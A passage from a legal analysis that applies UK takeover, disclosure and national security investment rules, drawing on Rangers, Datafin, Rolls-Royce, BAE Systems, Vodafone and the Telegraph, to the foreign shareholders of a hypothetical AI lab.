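King also said that the four had never agreed to vote together. The Committee did not think such an agreement was necessary, because people with a broadly common object who collaborate to buy a block of shares may be acting in concert without one. Two cloud providers that divided up a block of a lab's shares to gain control could therefore be a concert party even if neither had promised to vote with the other.

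King also argued that he wanted to help the club. The Committee accepted in 2019 that he had invested for love of Rangers and not for profit, but this affected only the penalty. The Panel asks whether people cooperated to obtain control, whatever their reasons. A supplier that joined others to take control of a lab because it thought the lab was unsafe would be in the same position as one that wanted to protect its sales.

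Finally, King said that NOAL had bought the shares and that independent trustees ran it. Here the Panel could rely on the Code's presumption that a person acts in concert with his family trusts. The broker's paperwork also described the purpose of the purchase as buying shares "for Mr Dave King", and the Takeover Appeal Board, the independent tribunal that hears appeals from the Committee, found no evidence that the trustees had exercised any judgement of their own. CMS Law-Now's *Acting in concert revisited* (2017) treats this willingness to look through corporate structures as one of the main lessons of the case.

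King did not attend the hearings before the Committee in 2016 or the Appeal Board in 2017. STV News' *Dave King breached financial rules in Rangers takeover* quotes the Board's observation that he had two years to rebut any presumption or inference and did not do so. So once the Panel has enough evidence to infer an understanding, an investor who only denies it is in much the same position as one subject to a presumption.

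### How long the remedy took

The Panel directed King to make the offer because his purchase had taken the group past 30%. At 20p a share, the remaining shares would have cost about £11 million, according to Scottish Financial News' *Judges publish reasons for rejecting Rangers chairman's appeal against court order*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2016 | The Executive rules that King must make an offer |
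| 5 December 2016 | The Hearings Committee upholds the ruling |
| 13 March 2017 | The Appeal Board dismisses King's appeal |
| 22 December 2017 | A judge of the Court of Session in Edinburgh orders him to announce an offer |
| 28 February 2018 | The court's appeal judges uphold the order |
| 27 April 2018 | The Panel begins contempt proceedings |
| 25 January 2019 | A company owned by a King family trust publishes an offer that complies with the Code |
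| 15 February 2019 | The offer lapses |

The Panel had never asked a court to enforce one of its rulings. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2018), the judges kept some discretion over whether to make an order but broadly deferred to the Panel. They rejected King's claim that he could not pay because he had no access to the trust's money. They found that he had truly controlled the funds that bought the shares and probably still did.

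The offer lapsed because the group's own shares and the acceptances came to 47.12%, below the required threshold of more than 50%. The Rangers board had always opposed an offer at 20p, because the shares had recently changed hands at about 27.5p. The Panel answered that shareholders could decide for themselves whether to accept. By the time they had the chance, King had chaired the company for almost four years, and he remained chairman afterwards.

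In October 2019 the Hearings Committee "cold-shouldered" King for four years, which barred regulated financial firms from acting for him in transactions under the Code. Oxford Law Blogs' *Disciplining Outsiders in UK Takeover Transactions* (2019) notes that this is a weak threat to somebody who makes a single acquisition with his own money. The sanction would probably be a stronger threat to a sovereign wealth fund that regularly buys British companies than to a chip supplier that wanted shares in one lab.

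Some concert parties take much longer to discover. In December 2023 the Hearings Committee ordered several people to compensate those who had held shares in MWB Group Holdings in January 2010. The case concerned a concert party that dated from 1997 and had undisclosed members. One of those ordered to pay appealed, and the Takeover Appeal Board (2024) recounts the case in its decision.

### A state investor that was not in concert

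The Panel reached the opposite conclusion in 1986, in a case about the Kuwait Investment Office (KIO), the London investment arm of the Kuwaiti state. Norton Opax was bidding for McCorquodale, a printing company, against Datafin, which some of McCorquodale's managers had formed. Datafin complained that KIO was secretly acting in concert with Norton Opax.

The Court of Appeal's *R v Panel on Takeovers and Mergers ex parte Datafin plc* (1987) sets out circumstances that looked suspicious. KIO had helped underwrite Norton Opax's offer by promising to buy new Norton Opax shares if necessary to fund the cash payments. It would earn about £350,000 if the bid succeeded and £35,000 if it failed. On 17 November, immediately after Datafin made a final offer of 315p a share, KIO bought about 2.4 million McCorquodale shares at 315.5p. One of Norton Opax's brokers had suggested the purchase. KIO then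 accepted Norton Opax's offer for those shares, although the cash version was worth only 303.3p.

If Norton Opax lost, KIO could sell to Datafin at 315p, losing half a penny a share, or about £12,000 in total. If Norton Opax won, KIO would earn an extra £315,000 in fees. It therefore had a strong reason to help Norton Opax whether or not anyone had asked it to.

The Panel Executive said it needed either direct evidence of concert or circumstances from which it should "on balance be inferred". It did not regard similar intentions alone as evidence of a concert party. KIO had also given a commercial reason for the purchase, saying it wanted a significant stake in the merged company. Norton Opax was offering shares as well as cash, and when it announced its final offer those shares were worth 340.7p per McCorquodale share, well above the price KIO paid. KIO had never met Norton Opax's management,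 and the main underwriters did not know who the others were.

The full Panel agreed with the Executive, and the Court of Appeal declined to interfere. The Panel also warned that underwriting fees of this kind could contribute to a presumption of concert in other cases, and that buying above the bid price would lead it to investigate more closely.

The 1986 definition was narrower than today's because it required people to cooperate "actively" and through buying shares. But the complaint failed for lack of any agreement or understanding, which the Code still requires. A more serious reason to be cautious about the decision is that the Panel made it within a week of the purchase and relied heavily on what the investors and brokers told it. King's denial might also have succeeded if the Panel had not seen his broker's emails.

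### Evidence against Example Lab's suppliers

Suppose the Code applied to Example Lab and the Panel suspected that the chip supplier and the two cloud providers, which together hold 29%, were acting in concert. Some of the evidence that looked suspicious at Rangers would not help prove it, because a private company normally arranges for investors in a funding round to buy on the same day, at the same price and through the same bank. The three suppliers would also have ordinary reasons to be in contact, since the cloud providers probably buy chips from the chip supplier.

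| Evidence | Likely weight |
|---|---|
| All three invested in the same round | Almost none |
| All three voted against the lab building its own data centres | Little, since each would lose sales |
| One told another how many shares it planned to buy | Some, and more if the other changed its own plans as a result |
| A list of directors whom the three would appoint together | Strong, especially if they would form a majority |
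| A discount on chips for a cloud provider that votes for the chip supplier's candidates for the board | Strong if those candidates would control the board |
| A message asking one supplier to stop buying so that the three stay under 30% | Very strong |

The suppliers' contracts with the lab would play roughly the same role as KIO's underwriting fees. A cloud provider that earned billions of pounds from the lab would have an obvious reason to support directors who favoured renting computing power, and so would its rival. The Panel might therefore investigate them more closely, but it would still need evidence of an understanding between them.

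Finding such evidence could be difficult, even though the Panel has a statutory power to demand documents. In Rangers, the broker Cantor Fitzgerald had copies of the emails that King said he had deleted. Investors that buy new shares directly from a lab may not use a broker, so the records might exist only at the suppliers, which are foreign companies.

### From 29% to 30%

Even if the Panel proved that the three suppliers were acting in concert, they would not have to make an offer, because their combined 29% is below the threshold. They could still block a special resolution. Letham proposed much the same position at Rangers in his email. His group's 19.7% and Artemis's 10% would have made 29.7%, and if King had stopped there, the four could have been a concert party without having to make an offer.

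At Example Lab, any of the three suppliers could take the group to the 30% threshold by buying 1% of the votes from a shareholder outside the group. Buying new shares would have a slightly smaller effect, because they also increase the total. If the lab had 100 shares and issued *x* new ones to the chip supplier alone, the group would reach 30% when (29 + *x*) / (100 + *x*) = 0.3, which is about 1.43 new shares.

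The group would also pass 30% if State B's fund joined it. Because the four already own their shares, they would not have to make an offer until one of them bought more, though Sagayam notes that a single share would be enough. But if an email showed that the fund had joined before it bought its 6%, that purchase would itself have required an offer.

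## Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems: how special-share articles count foreign holdings

The Takeover Code would have let the Rangers investors keep all their shares if they had promptly offered to buy everyone else's. Rolls-Royce, which makes the reactors for Britain's nuclear submarines, and BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms manufacturer, have a stricter rule that bars any foreign person from holding more than about 15% of their votes, whatever that person is willing to pay. The rule is in each company's articles of association, and the British government has a special share that stops the other shareholders from removing it.

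The limit applies to each foreign person separately, so its effect on a group depends on when the articles treat one investor as having an interest in another's shares. The two companies define an interest differently, and neither uses the Takeover Code's definition of acting in concert.

### What the government can veto

Rolls-Royce's special share is a £1 share without a vote. Under Article 18 of the company's articles (Rolls-Royce, 2022), only a minister or somebody acting for the Crown can hold it. The company needs the holder's written consent to wind itself up voluntarily or to change certain articles, including Article 18, the foreign ownership limit in Article 54 and the rules on directors' nationality.

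The government can also veto the sale of all or a material part of the submarine reactor business or of the group's assets as a whole. A part is material if it accounts for at least 25% of the net assets or of the average profits over three years, or if the sale price is at least 25% of the net assets. Article 18 adds connected sales together, so the company could not avoid the veto by selling 30% of the reactor business in three linked deals of 10% each. It also treats an issue of new shares in a subsidiary as a sale if the company loses control of the subsidiary as a result.

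The special share described in Article 11 of the articles of BAE Systems (2025) gives the government less power than the one in Rolls-Royce. It protects the foreign ownership limit in Article 33 and the nationality rules, but gives no veto over the sale of a business. The government can convert it into one ordinary voting share.

Neither special share lets a minister reject a particular investor. A foreign company can buy 14% of Rolls-Royce without asking the special shareholder, although national security law may separately require approval. The directors of either company can make regulations that modify the protected articles if the special shareholder approves. They could use this power to let an investor go above 15%, but not to reduce the limit below 15%, which protects foreign shareholders from a board and a minister who want to force them out.

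### Who counts as foreign

Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems both treat a company as foreign unless it is incorporated in the UK and has its principal place of business and central management there. For this purpose the UK includes the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man. Foreign governments and their departments and agencies also count as "Foreign Corporations". The articles do not distinguish between allies and other countries, so an American pension fund and a Chinese state fund face the same 15% limit.

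Under the articles of both Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, a company incorporated and run in the UK can still count as foreign if foreigners control it. Both use two tests: whether at least a third of the company's directors are foreign or usually follow foreigners' instructions, and whether foreigners hold more than 30% of its votes. Rolls-Royce counts a company as foreign only if it meets both tests, while BAE Systems requires only one.

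The two companies' tests can classify the same shareholder differently. In March 2002 foreign investors held 44.6% of Rolls-Royce, whose articles then required 75% of the board to be British. If Rolls-Royce had been a shareholder in another company, it would have counted as British under its own present test, because too few of its directors could be foreign, but as foreign under BAE Systems' present test. Many large British companies with international shareholders probably also count as foreign under BAE Systems' test, although this affects them only if they want more than 15% of BAE Systems.

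Both versions count votes held by foreign individuals and foreign corporations, but not votes held by a British company under foreign control. A foreign investor could therefore put two British companies between itself and the shares, and the lower one would have no foreign shareholders as the articles define them. The lower company would still count as foreign under BAE Systems' articles if its directors took instructions from abroad, but not under Rolls-Royce's. This gap would seldom help an investor that controlled both British companies, because the definition of an interest attributes their shares to the investor anyway.

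### What Rolls-Royce counts as an interest

Article 54 takes its definition of an interest from DTR 5, the rules for disclosing large stakes in listed companies to the market. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, publishes them in its *Disclosure Guidance and Transparency Rules*. According to the FCA's *DTR 5 Vote Holder and Issuer Notification Rules*, an investor in a UK company must notify the company on reaching 3% of the votes and on crossing each whole percentage point above that. At Rolls-Royce, any interest that would count towards such a notification also counts towards the 15% limit.

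An investor's total under DTR 5 can include votes that belong to somebody else. The FCA's *DTR 5.2 Acquisition or disposal of major proportions of voting rights* lists eight cases, including votes that the investor can cast as a proxy at its own discretion and votes on shares it holds as security for a loan, if it controls the votes and declares that it will use them. The FCA does not expect any other significant category. The list has been in force since 2007, and the FCA last updated the chapter in October 2025.

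Cases (a) and (e) matter most for investors who might cooperate. Case (a) covers votes held by a third party whose agreement with the investor obliges both to adopt, by voting in concert, "a lasting common policy towards the management of the issuer". Case (e) covers votes held by an undertaking that the investor controls.

Case (a) is narrower than the Takeover Code's definition in that it requires an agreement that obliges the parties to follow a lasting policy of voting together. The Rangers investors had never agreed to vote together, so DTR 5 would probably have counted King's shares separately from Letham's. But case (a) is wider in that it does not require any aim of obtaining control. If two cloud providers signed a five-year agreement to vote against a lab building its own data centres, DTR 5 would probably add their votes together, while the Code might not.

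A single vote is unlikely to amount to a lasting policy, and an unspoken expectation is unlikely to oblige anyone to act. Investors can therefore stay out of case (a) by keeping their arrangement loose, which would not help them under the Code.

For case (e), the FCA's *parent undertaking* definition requires a majority of the votes, a right to appoint or remove most of the board, or a right to exercise dominant influence through the company's constitution or a contract. These tests are harder to meet than the Code's 30% threshold. If State A's first fund owned 30% of Example Lab's first cloud provider, the Code would add the provider's 12% to State A's total. DTR 5 would normally leave it out unless the fund had more than half the provider's votes or some other form of control.

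A state may not technically count as the parent of the funds it controls. The FCA's definition of *controlled undertaking* covers most subsidiaries as company law defines them, and company law uses "undertaking" for companies, partnerships and associations that carry on a business, which may not include a government. If State A owned its two funds through a state holding company, that company would clearly be their parent. If two ministries each owned a fund directly, their lawyers could argue that nobody had an interest in both. The argument would be weaker if the funds held the shares on the state's behalf, because another of the eight cases covers votes that a third party holds in its own name for somebody else.

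DTR 5 also makes an exception for fund managers. Under the FCA's *DTR 5.4 Aggregation of managed holdings*, a parent does not normally have to add shares that a subsidiary manages for investors to its own if the subsidiary votes independently. The parent can lose the exception without telling the subsidiary how to cast a particular vote, because the FCA also treats a general instruction as an "indirect instruction" if it limits the subsidiary's discretion in order to serve the parent's business interests. A state that told its fund manager to support the national chip industry might have given an indirect instruction.

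Options can count toward the limit before the investor holds the votes attached to the shares. If Example Lab's chip supplier had an option to buy 7.5% of the lab from a British fund, DTR 5 would add that to its 8%, and the total of 15.5% would breach Rolls-Royce's limit. A right to subscribe for new shares would not count, because the rule on options applies only to shares the company has already issued. If the lab had 100 shares and gave the supplier a warrant over 10 new ones, the supplier would stay at 8% until it used the warrant, then rise to 18 / 110 = 16.4%. AI labs often use warrants and convertible notes to pay suppliers or raise money.

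### BAE Systems' wider definition

Article 33 of BAE Systems' articles starts from DTR 5 and adds any right under an agreement "to control, influence or participate in" the use of the rights attached to a share. An agreement can be an informal understanding, and the article expressly covers understandings unrelated to buying shares or obtaining control. An arrangement that is not legally binding counts only if it is mutual, meaning each side expects something of the other.

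If Example Lab had this article, an unwritten understanding between the two cloud providers to vote against new data centres would probably give each an interest in the other's shares, so each would count as holding 21% under the limit. The understanding would probably fall outside DTR 5 because it would not bind them, and outside the Takeover Code because they would not be seeking control.

For investors who support the founders, it matters whether a voting promise is mutual. If a foreign cloud provider with 12% of the shares promised to vote with the founders, the founders would gain an interest in its shares, but they are British and have no limit. If the founders, who hold 20%, promised in return to vote for the provider's board candidate, the provider would also gain an interest in their shares, and its total would rise to 32%.

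The article also favours the government when ownership is uncertain, because if the directors make reasonable enquiries and still cannot tell whether somebody has an interest in certain shares, that person counts as having one. The effect is similar to that of the Code's presumptions but does not depend on a list of relationships. An investor that refuses to explain its dealings with another shareholder therefore risks having the board add their holdings together.

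Such a wide definition works reasonably well at a listed company, where most shareholders have no contract with each other. It would cause trouble at a private AI lab, where a shareholders' agreement usually gives investors a right of first refusal over each other's shares. Article 33 counts "any right relating to the retention or disposal of any Share" as an interest. If all six of Example Lab's foreign investors had a right of first refusal over everybody else's shares, on a literal reading each would have an interest in the whole company, and even State B's fund, with 6%, would be in breach as soon as it signed the agreement.

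BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce have both used the language of concert parties to describe their limits. BAE Systems' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) refers to a requirement that "no foreign person, or foreign persons acting in concert" may have more than a 15% voting interest. Article 33 does not contain the phrase "acting in concert". The report's wording is a fair summary but a little narrow, because the phrase as the Takeover Code uses it would leave out understandings that do not aim at control.

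The phrase fits Rolls-Royce's present articles less well. Rolls-Royce's *Foreign Shareholding Limit* (2002) said that the 15% limit applied to a group of foreign shareholders acting in concert. Today's Article 54 has no such words, and its definition of an interest depends entirely on DTR 5. As a result, foreign investors with an informal plan to take control of Rolls-Royce could be a concert party under the Takeover Code and still hold 14% each without breaching Article 54. In guidance on a separate regime, which governs who may control a financial firm, the FCA treats acting in concert and an agreement on a lasting common policy as two situations that can overlap.

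Both companies' articles refer to DTR 5 as amended from time to time, so the FCA can change the effect of the 15% limits by changing its disclosure rules. It would not need the consent of the special shareholder or the other shareholders.

### How the boards enforce the limit

Each company's board enforces its limit, and the government has no formal role in individual cases. At Rolls-Royce, the board can ask any shareholder who notifies an interest of 3% or more whether it is foreign. The board can require evidence, and it can decide that the shareholder is foreign regardless of what the shareholder declares.

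Once the board knows that a foreign person has reached 15%, it must send a notice to the registered holders of the shares. They have 21 days, or longer if the board allows it, to sell enough to bring the foreign person below the limit. If they do not, the board must arrange the sale as far as it can. The former holder receives the proceeds, minus the costs of the sale and without interest.

In the meantime the holder cannot vote the shares covered by the notice. At Rolls-Royce the votes pass to the chairman of the meeting, who can cast them at his discretion, while at BAE Systems nobody casts them. This difference can affect the result of a vote.

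BAE Systems' directors can also act before they register a new holder. They must first obtain a declaration of whether the shares will be foreign-held, and they keep a separate register of foreign-held shares. They must refuse to register a transfer or a new issue of shares if they believe it would leave a foreign person above the limit. If Example Lab had adopted BAE Systems' article, its directors could not have registered the chip supplier's 10 warrant shares.

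| | Rolls-Royce, Article 54 | BAE Systems, Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the limit | 15% or more | More than 15% |
| British company under foreign control | A third of directors and over 30% of votes | A third of directors or over 30% of votes |
| Interests that count | Those in DTR 5 | Those in DTR 5, and rights under any understanding to influence votes |
| Purchase that would breach the limit | Notice afterwards | Directors refuse to register it |
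| Votes after a notice | Chairman casts them | Nobody casts them |
| Time to sell | 21 days or longer | 21 days or longer |

Both sets of articles make the directors' decisions final and excuse them from giving reasons. This is much faster than the Takeover Code process was at Rangers, but it gives the investor little protection. Company law would presumably still require the directors to use the power for its proper purpose, but a shareholder who did not know their reasons would find it hard to prove that they had misused it.

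The other risk is that the board does nothing. Rolls-Royce's directors may generally assume that shares are not foreign-held unless something has identified them as such. An AI lab's directors might also be reluctant to send a disposal notice to the company that supplies its chips or is about to lead its next funding round. As a member of the company, the government could probably ask a court to make the board follow the articles. But it would first have to find out about the breach, and the special share gives it no right to inspect the interests that shareholders declare.

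Rolls-Royce still had its special share in issue at the end of 2025, according to its *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026). BAE Systems' shareholders amended its articles in May 2025, and Article 33 now defines DTR 5 as the rules in force on 1 January 2025, with any later changes.

### The abolished limit on all foreign holdings

Until 2002 both companies also had a category cap, which limited the combined holdings of all foreign investors. The government had let the cap rise since it privatised the companies in the 1980s, and by 2002 it was 49.5%.

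On 25 March 2002 foreigners held 48.79% of BAE Systems' ordinary shares, 0.71 percentage points below the 49.5% cap. The next day the government agreed that both BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce could remove the cap. BAE Systems (2002) said that if foreign holdings passed 49.5% before its annual general meeting on 3 May, it would have to send out notices requiring foreign holders to transfer the excess shares. The transfers would not take place until after the meeting, and the company would withdraw the notices if shareholders approved removing the cap.

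The holders of those shares could not have voted at the meeting. The cap could therefore have kept some foreign shareholders from voting on whether to abolish it, even if each held only a fraction of 1% and had bought through an ordinary stockbroker.

Rolls-Royce had more room below the cap, with foreign holdings of 44.6%. It published the figure every month and promised to tell the market if the total went above 46%. On 30 May 2002, its shareholders approved removing the cap (Rolls-Royce, 2002) and reduced the required proportion of British directors from 75% to a simple majority. The 15% limit on each foreign holder remained.

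BAE Systems' chairman, Sir Richard Evans, welcomed the change as a sign that the company had become a more global business. European law was probably part of the background, though neither company mentioned it. EU law protects the free movement of capital between member states, and the European Commission believed many golden shares breached that protection. By 2002 the Commission had taken Britain to the European Court of Justice over the special share in BAA, the airport operator.

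On 4 June 2002, five days after the Rolls-Royce meeting, the Court decided three cases on golden shares. It ruled against Portugal, which had limited foreign investment in privatised companies, and against France, which required approval for large holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine. It accepted Belgium's narrower powers to protect energy supplies through two energy companies, because ministers could object only after a decision had been made, had to meet strict deadlines and had to give reasons that a court could review.

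In May 2003 the Court ruled against Britain in the BAA case. BAA's articles barred anyone from holding more than 15% of the votes and required the government's consent to sell certain airports. Britain argued that these were ordinary terms of a private company's constitution. The Court disagreed, because the government had used its public powers to put them there.

BAA's 15% limit also applied to British investors, so it was less discriminatory on its face than the limits at Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems. The defence companies' limits may have survived because the EU treaties allow member states to protect their essential security interests in arms production. That exception would have been harder to use for an AI lab whose products were mostly civilian. Britain has since left the EU, so these judgments no longer prevent it from putting a foreign ownership cap in a company's articles, although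 trade and investment treaties might.

### Example Lab under each limit

A private company could not copy Rolls-Royce's article unchanged, because DTR 5 defines "shares" as shares that trade on a market. No interest in an unlisted lab would require a notification, so an investor could argue that nothing counted towards the limit. BAE Systems' article avoids this problem by applying DTR 5 as if it covered all the company's shares. The results below assume that Example Lab's article does the same under either design, and that its investors have no rights over each other's shares except those shown.

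| Investors and their relationship | Combined votes | Rolls-Royce's limit | BAE Systems' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A's two funds, both under its control | 16% | Breach | Breach |
| State A's two funds, if they count separately | 8% each | No breach | No breach |
| Two cloud providers with an informal understanding on votes | 21% | Probably no breach | Breach |
| Two cloud providers with a binding long-term voting agreement | 21% | Breach | Breach |
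| Three suppliers with no understanding | 29% | No breach | No breach |

State A is the only investor that would clearly exceed the limits, because it has an interest in 16% of the lab through its two funds. BAE Systems' article allows 15%, so State A could comply by selling exactly 1% of the lab to a British investor. Under Rolls-Royce's article, it would have to sell slightly more, because its interest must be below 15%. Neither sale would change much, since State A would keep almost all its votes.

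The suspension of votes could have a larger effect. Suppose the notices covered all of State A's shares and the lab held a meeting before the sale. Under Rolls-Royce's article, the chairman would cast State A's 16%. Under BAE Systems' article, those votes could not be cast. Only 84 votes in every 100 would remain, so until the sale the three foreign suppliers' share would rise from 29% to 34.5%, and the British shareholders' share from 49% to 58.3%.

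The suppliers escape both limits as long as they have no understanding, because the largest of them has only 12%.

The old 49.5% cap would apply to all six foreign investors, who together hold 51%, but they would only have to sell 1.5% of the lab between them. If each sold in proportion to its holding, the three suppliers would still have 28.1%, enough to block a special resolution. If the most recent buyer had to sell first, State B's fund, which has the smallest stake, might have to make the entire sale. If all the foreign investors voted together after the sale, they would have a majority at any meeting where slightly more than one percentage point of the British votes went unused.

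The cap would restrict the lab more when it next needed money. Once foreign holdings reached 49.5%, foreigners could take at most 49.5% of any new issue, unless British investors bought existing shares from them. If the lab wanted to raise £10 billion, at least £5.05 billion would have to come from British investors. BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce operated under the cap for years, but as established companies they did not need to raise sums of that size from new shareholders every year or two.

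## Vodafone and the Telegraph: British rules for foreign state investors

A lab that the government never owned will not have an article like those of Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems unless its shareholders adopt one, so ministers worried about its investors have to rely on legislation. British legislation worked differently in two recent cases involving money from the United Arab Emirates. The government used a general national security law to set conditions on an Emirati company's influence over Vodafone, the mobile phone operator. When investors backed by Abu Dhabi tried to buy the Telegraph newspapers, Parliament passed a special ban, and later replaced part of it with a percentage limit on the combined stake of all state investors.

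### Four kinds of control

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* lets the government review a purchase that may threaten national security, and then block it or attach conditions. The Act came into force on 4 January 2022 and applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones. The government can review an investment in a company only if somebody gains, or is about to gain, one of four kinds of control.

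| What the investor gains | Level | Needs approval first in the AI sector |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Over 25%, over 50%, or 75% and above | Yes |
| Votes | Over 25%, over 50%, or 75% and above | Yes |
| Power over resolutions | Enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution | Yes |
| Material influence | No percentage | No |

The third kind can apply to a small holding. If Example Lab's articles required 90% support for any sale of its models to a foreign government, the first cloud provider could block such a sale with its 12%. It would then have control under the Act, although its stake is less than half the 25% threshold.

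Investors have to notify the government of the first three kinds of control if the company works in one of 17 sensitive areas of the economy, including artificial intelligence. A purchase that needs approval and does not get it is void. Investors do not have to notify the government if they gain only material influence, but the government can call in the investment within six months of learning about it, and no later than five years after it took place.

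The government reviews many deals but rarely prohibits one. According to Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*, it received 1,324 notifications in 2025/26 and made nine final orders, eight of which allowed the deal to go ahead on conditions. About a third of the final orders concerned buyers linked to China, although such buyers made a small share of the notifications.

The government plans to narrow the AI category. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office announced in *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* that companies using "off-the-shelf" AI would no longer be covered, while those that develop or modify advanced AI would be. Macfarlanes' *What's Caught And What's Not?* (2026) reports that the number of sensitive areas will rise from 17 to 19. The new definitions need secondary legislation, which the government had not laid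 before Parliament by September 2026.

Example Lab develops its own models, so the change would not affect it directly, but it might affect the lab's suppliers. Mondaq's *Reform Of The UK NSI Act* says the category for data infrastructure will expand to cover all data centres that third parties operate, including those of some cloud providers. A state fund that wanted more than 25% of a British cloud provider would then probably need approval even if it owned no shares in a lab.

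### How the Act joins holdings

Schedule 1 to the Act determines when one investor's shares count towards another's total. If it links several investors, each is treated as holding everything the group holds.

The first link is a joint interest, meaning that two investors own shares together. Shoosmiths' *The National Security and Investment Act 2021* gives the example of two people who agree to buy 40% of a company jointly. The Act treats each of them as holding 40%, rather than 20%.

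In a joint arrangement, investors with separate shares agree to use all or substantially all of their rights together, in a way settled in advance. The arrangement can be an unenforceable understanding or a custom, provided it has some degree of stability. If Example Lab's two cloud providers agreed only to vote against new data centres, they would probably not have a joint arrangement, because each could still vote as it liked on everything else.

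Connected persons are companies in the same group or members of the same family. The family rule includes nieces, in-laws and former spouses, so shares that a founder's former spouse received in a divorce could count towards the founder's total.

The Act also counts stakes held through chains of ownership, but only where each link is a majority stake or gives equivalent control, such as the right to appoint most of the board. State A would therefore hold 16% of Example Lab through its two funds if it had a majority of the votes in both. The Takeover Panel can treat a state's funds as separate if they are run independently, but Schedule 1 has no such exception for majority stakes. If State A had 40% of the first cloud provider's votes and no other power over it, the Code would add the provider's 12% to State A's total, but the Act would not.

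The Act can treat someone who controls a right as holding it, even if someone else owns the share. If State B's fund could vote only with State A's consent, the Act would treat State A as holding the fund's 6%, bringing State A's total to 22%. Conditional rights usually count only once the condition has occurred. If the chip supplier lent the lab money and would receive extra votes after a missed payment, those votes would not count before a default unless the supplier could cause the default itself.

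The last and widest link covers investors who "share a common purpose" in relation to a company, each of whom counts as holding the combined interests of all of them. Schedule 1 gives the example of investors who co-ordinate their influence on the company's activities, operations, governance or strategy. They do not need to be seeking control, as they would under the Takeover Code, or to have a binding agreement on a lasting policy, as they would under the main test in the disclosure rules that Rolls-Royce uses.

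### Whether the suppliers' 29% would count as one holding

If Example Lab's chip supplier and two cloud providers agreed to press the lab to keep renting computing power, they would be co-ordinating their influence on its strategy. Each would count as holding their combined 29%, which is above the 25% threshold. If the two cloud providers already had such an understanding and the chip supplier joined it before buying its 8%, that purchase would take the group from 21% to 29%. Because Example Lab is an AI company, the purchase would then need the government's approval first.

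If the understanding came to light years later, the purchase would turn out to have been void from the beginning, and the lab might already have spent the money it raised by issuing the shares. The Act allows the government to validate such a purchase afterwards, but the investor would need the government to agree. A lab therefore has its own reason to ask investors in each funding round whether they have discussed the company with one another.

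The position is less clear if the three suppliers have the same interest but have never discussed it. Under Schedule 1, cases of common purpose "include (but are not limited to)" co-ordination, which implies that investors could have a common purpose without co-ordinating. The paragraph does not mention any agreement or arrangement. A minister could argue that three companies that all need the lab to keep buying their products have a common purpose in the ordinary sense of the words.

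That reading probably goes too far. Almost all investors want the company to succeed, so if similar aims were enough, every shareholder in Example Lab would count as holding 100% of it. "Share" also suggests that the investors know of one another's purpose and pursue it together. On the narrower reading, the Act would treat the suppliers as holding 8%, 12% and 9%, and none of them would have to notify the government.

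Even the narrower reading could cause trouble at a private lab. Investors who sign a shareholders' agreement often promise to vote for each other's board candidates, which looks like co-ordination on governance. If that were a common purpose, a fund with 1% would have to seek approval whenever the signatories together held more than 25%. Lawyers deal with this doubt by notifying the government as a precaution, and it clears most deals without calling them in. That burden is more tolerable than the one under BAE Systems' article, where a similarly wide definition could force the fund to sell.

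### The Vodafone order

The UK government did not need to combine different investors' shares in the Vodafone case. The investor was Emirates Telecommunications Group Company (e&), which is majority owned by the UAE government. *Minority Stakes* (Fearns, 2024) dates e&'s purchase of a minority stake to May 2022 and its "Strategic Relationship Agreement" with Vodafone to May 2023. The stake had reached 14.6% by the time of the order, according to *UK says e& stake in Vodafone poses national security risks* (Tomás, 2024).

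On 24 January 2024 the UK government made a final order under the Act. Its notice, *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (2024), states that the relationship agreement would enable e& "materially to influence the policy" of Vodafone. The law firm McGuireWoods cites the case as an example of the Act's wide reach, because the government applied it to an agreement between a company and an existing shareholder.

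The risks arose because Vodafone supplies services to many government departments, including services that support national security, and contributes to the country's cyber security. It also has strategic undersea cables between Britain and the United States, as Travers Smith notes.

The government imposed three conditions:

- Vodafone and e& must notify it if they change or end the agreement.
- They must meet requirements on the membership of Vodafone's board and its committees, and on what the committees do.
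- Vodafone must set up a national security committee to oversee sensitive work.

The published notice gives no further detail on the board requirements and mentions no limit on the number of shares e& may hold. Two days later the Deputy Prime Minister, Oliver Dowden, said that the government had approved the agreement and that the Act was "entirely country-agnostic" (Dowden 2024, *2024 Statement on Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC*).

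Conditions of this kind would suit a frontier lab that has accepted a supplier as a shareholder and cannot easily do without it. At Example Lab, the government could keep the first cloud provider's director out of the lab's work for the intelligence agencies without changing the provider's 12% stake or its contract. The government would have to show that the provider had material influence, but not that its stake had reached any particular percentage.

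The Act can also apply when an investor gets no shares in the company and no influence over it. It covers the purchase of assets, including software, trade secrets and algorithms, and gaining the right to use an asset, or to direct its use, can be enough. A licence that let the chip supplier run Example Lab's most capable model on its own machines would probably qualify.

The Vodafone order is a limited model for dealing with several investors because it governs the relationship between e& and Vodafone. Its published conditions would not require e& to report an understanding with another shareholder. If that shareholder held more than 10.4%, the two would together have more than 25% of Vodafone, but the government would have to learn that they were co-ordinating before it could act. Six separate orders at Example Lab might control what each foreign investor could see and whom it could appoint,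 but leave all six free to vote the same way.

### The ban on foreign states in newspapers

In June 2023 Lloyds Bank took control of the Telegraph newspapers' parent company to recover money owed by the Barclay family. Press Gazette's *Axel Springer promises 'AI-powered transformation' as it completes Telegraph deal* reports that RedBird IMI, a venture that got most of its money for the deal from the UAE, agreed to pay off £1.2 billion of the family's debts to acquire the papers. The Telegraph's editor led a newsroom revolt, and the Conservative government changed the law.

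The ban is in Schedule 7 to the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, which Parliament passed in May 2024 and backdated to 13 March. It works differently from the national security regime at almost every step. If the culture secretary has reasonable grounds to suspect that a foreign power may gain influence over a newspaper, she must issue a notice to the CMA, which investigates and reports. If the CMA believes the foreign power has gained or would gain influence, she must reverse or prevent the deal. She cannot decide that the risk is small or that conditions like Vodafone's would be enough.

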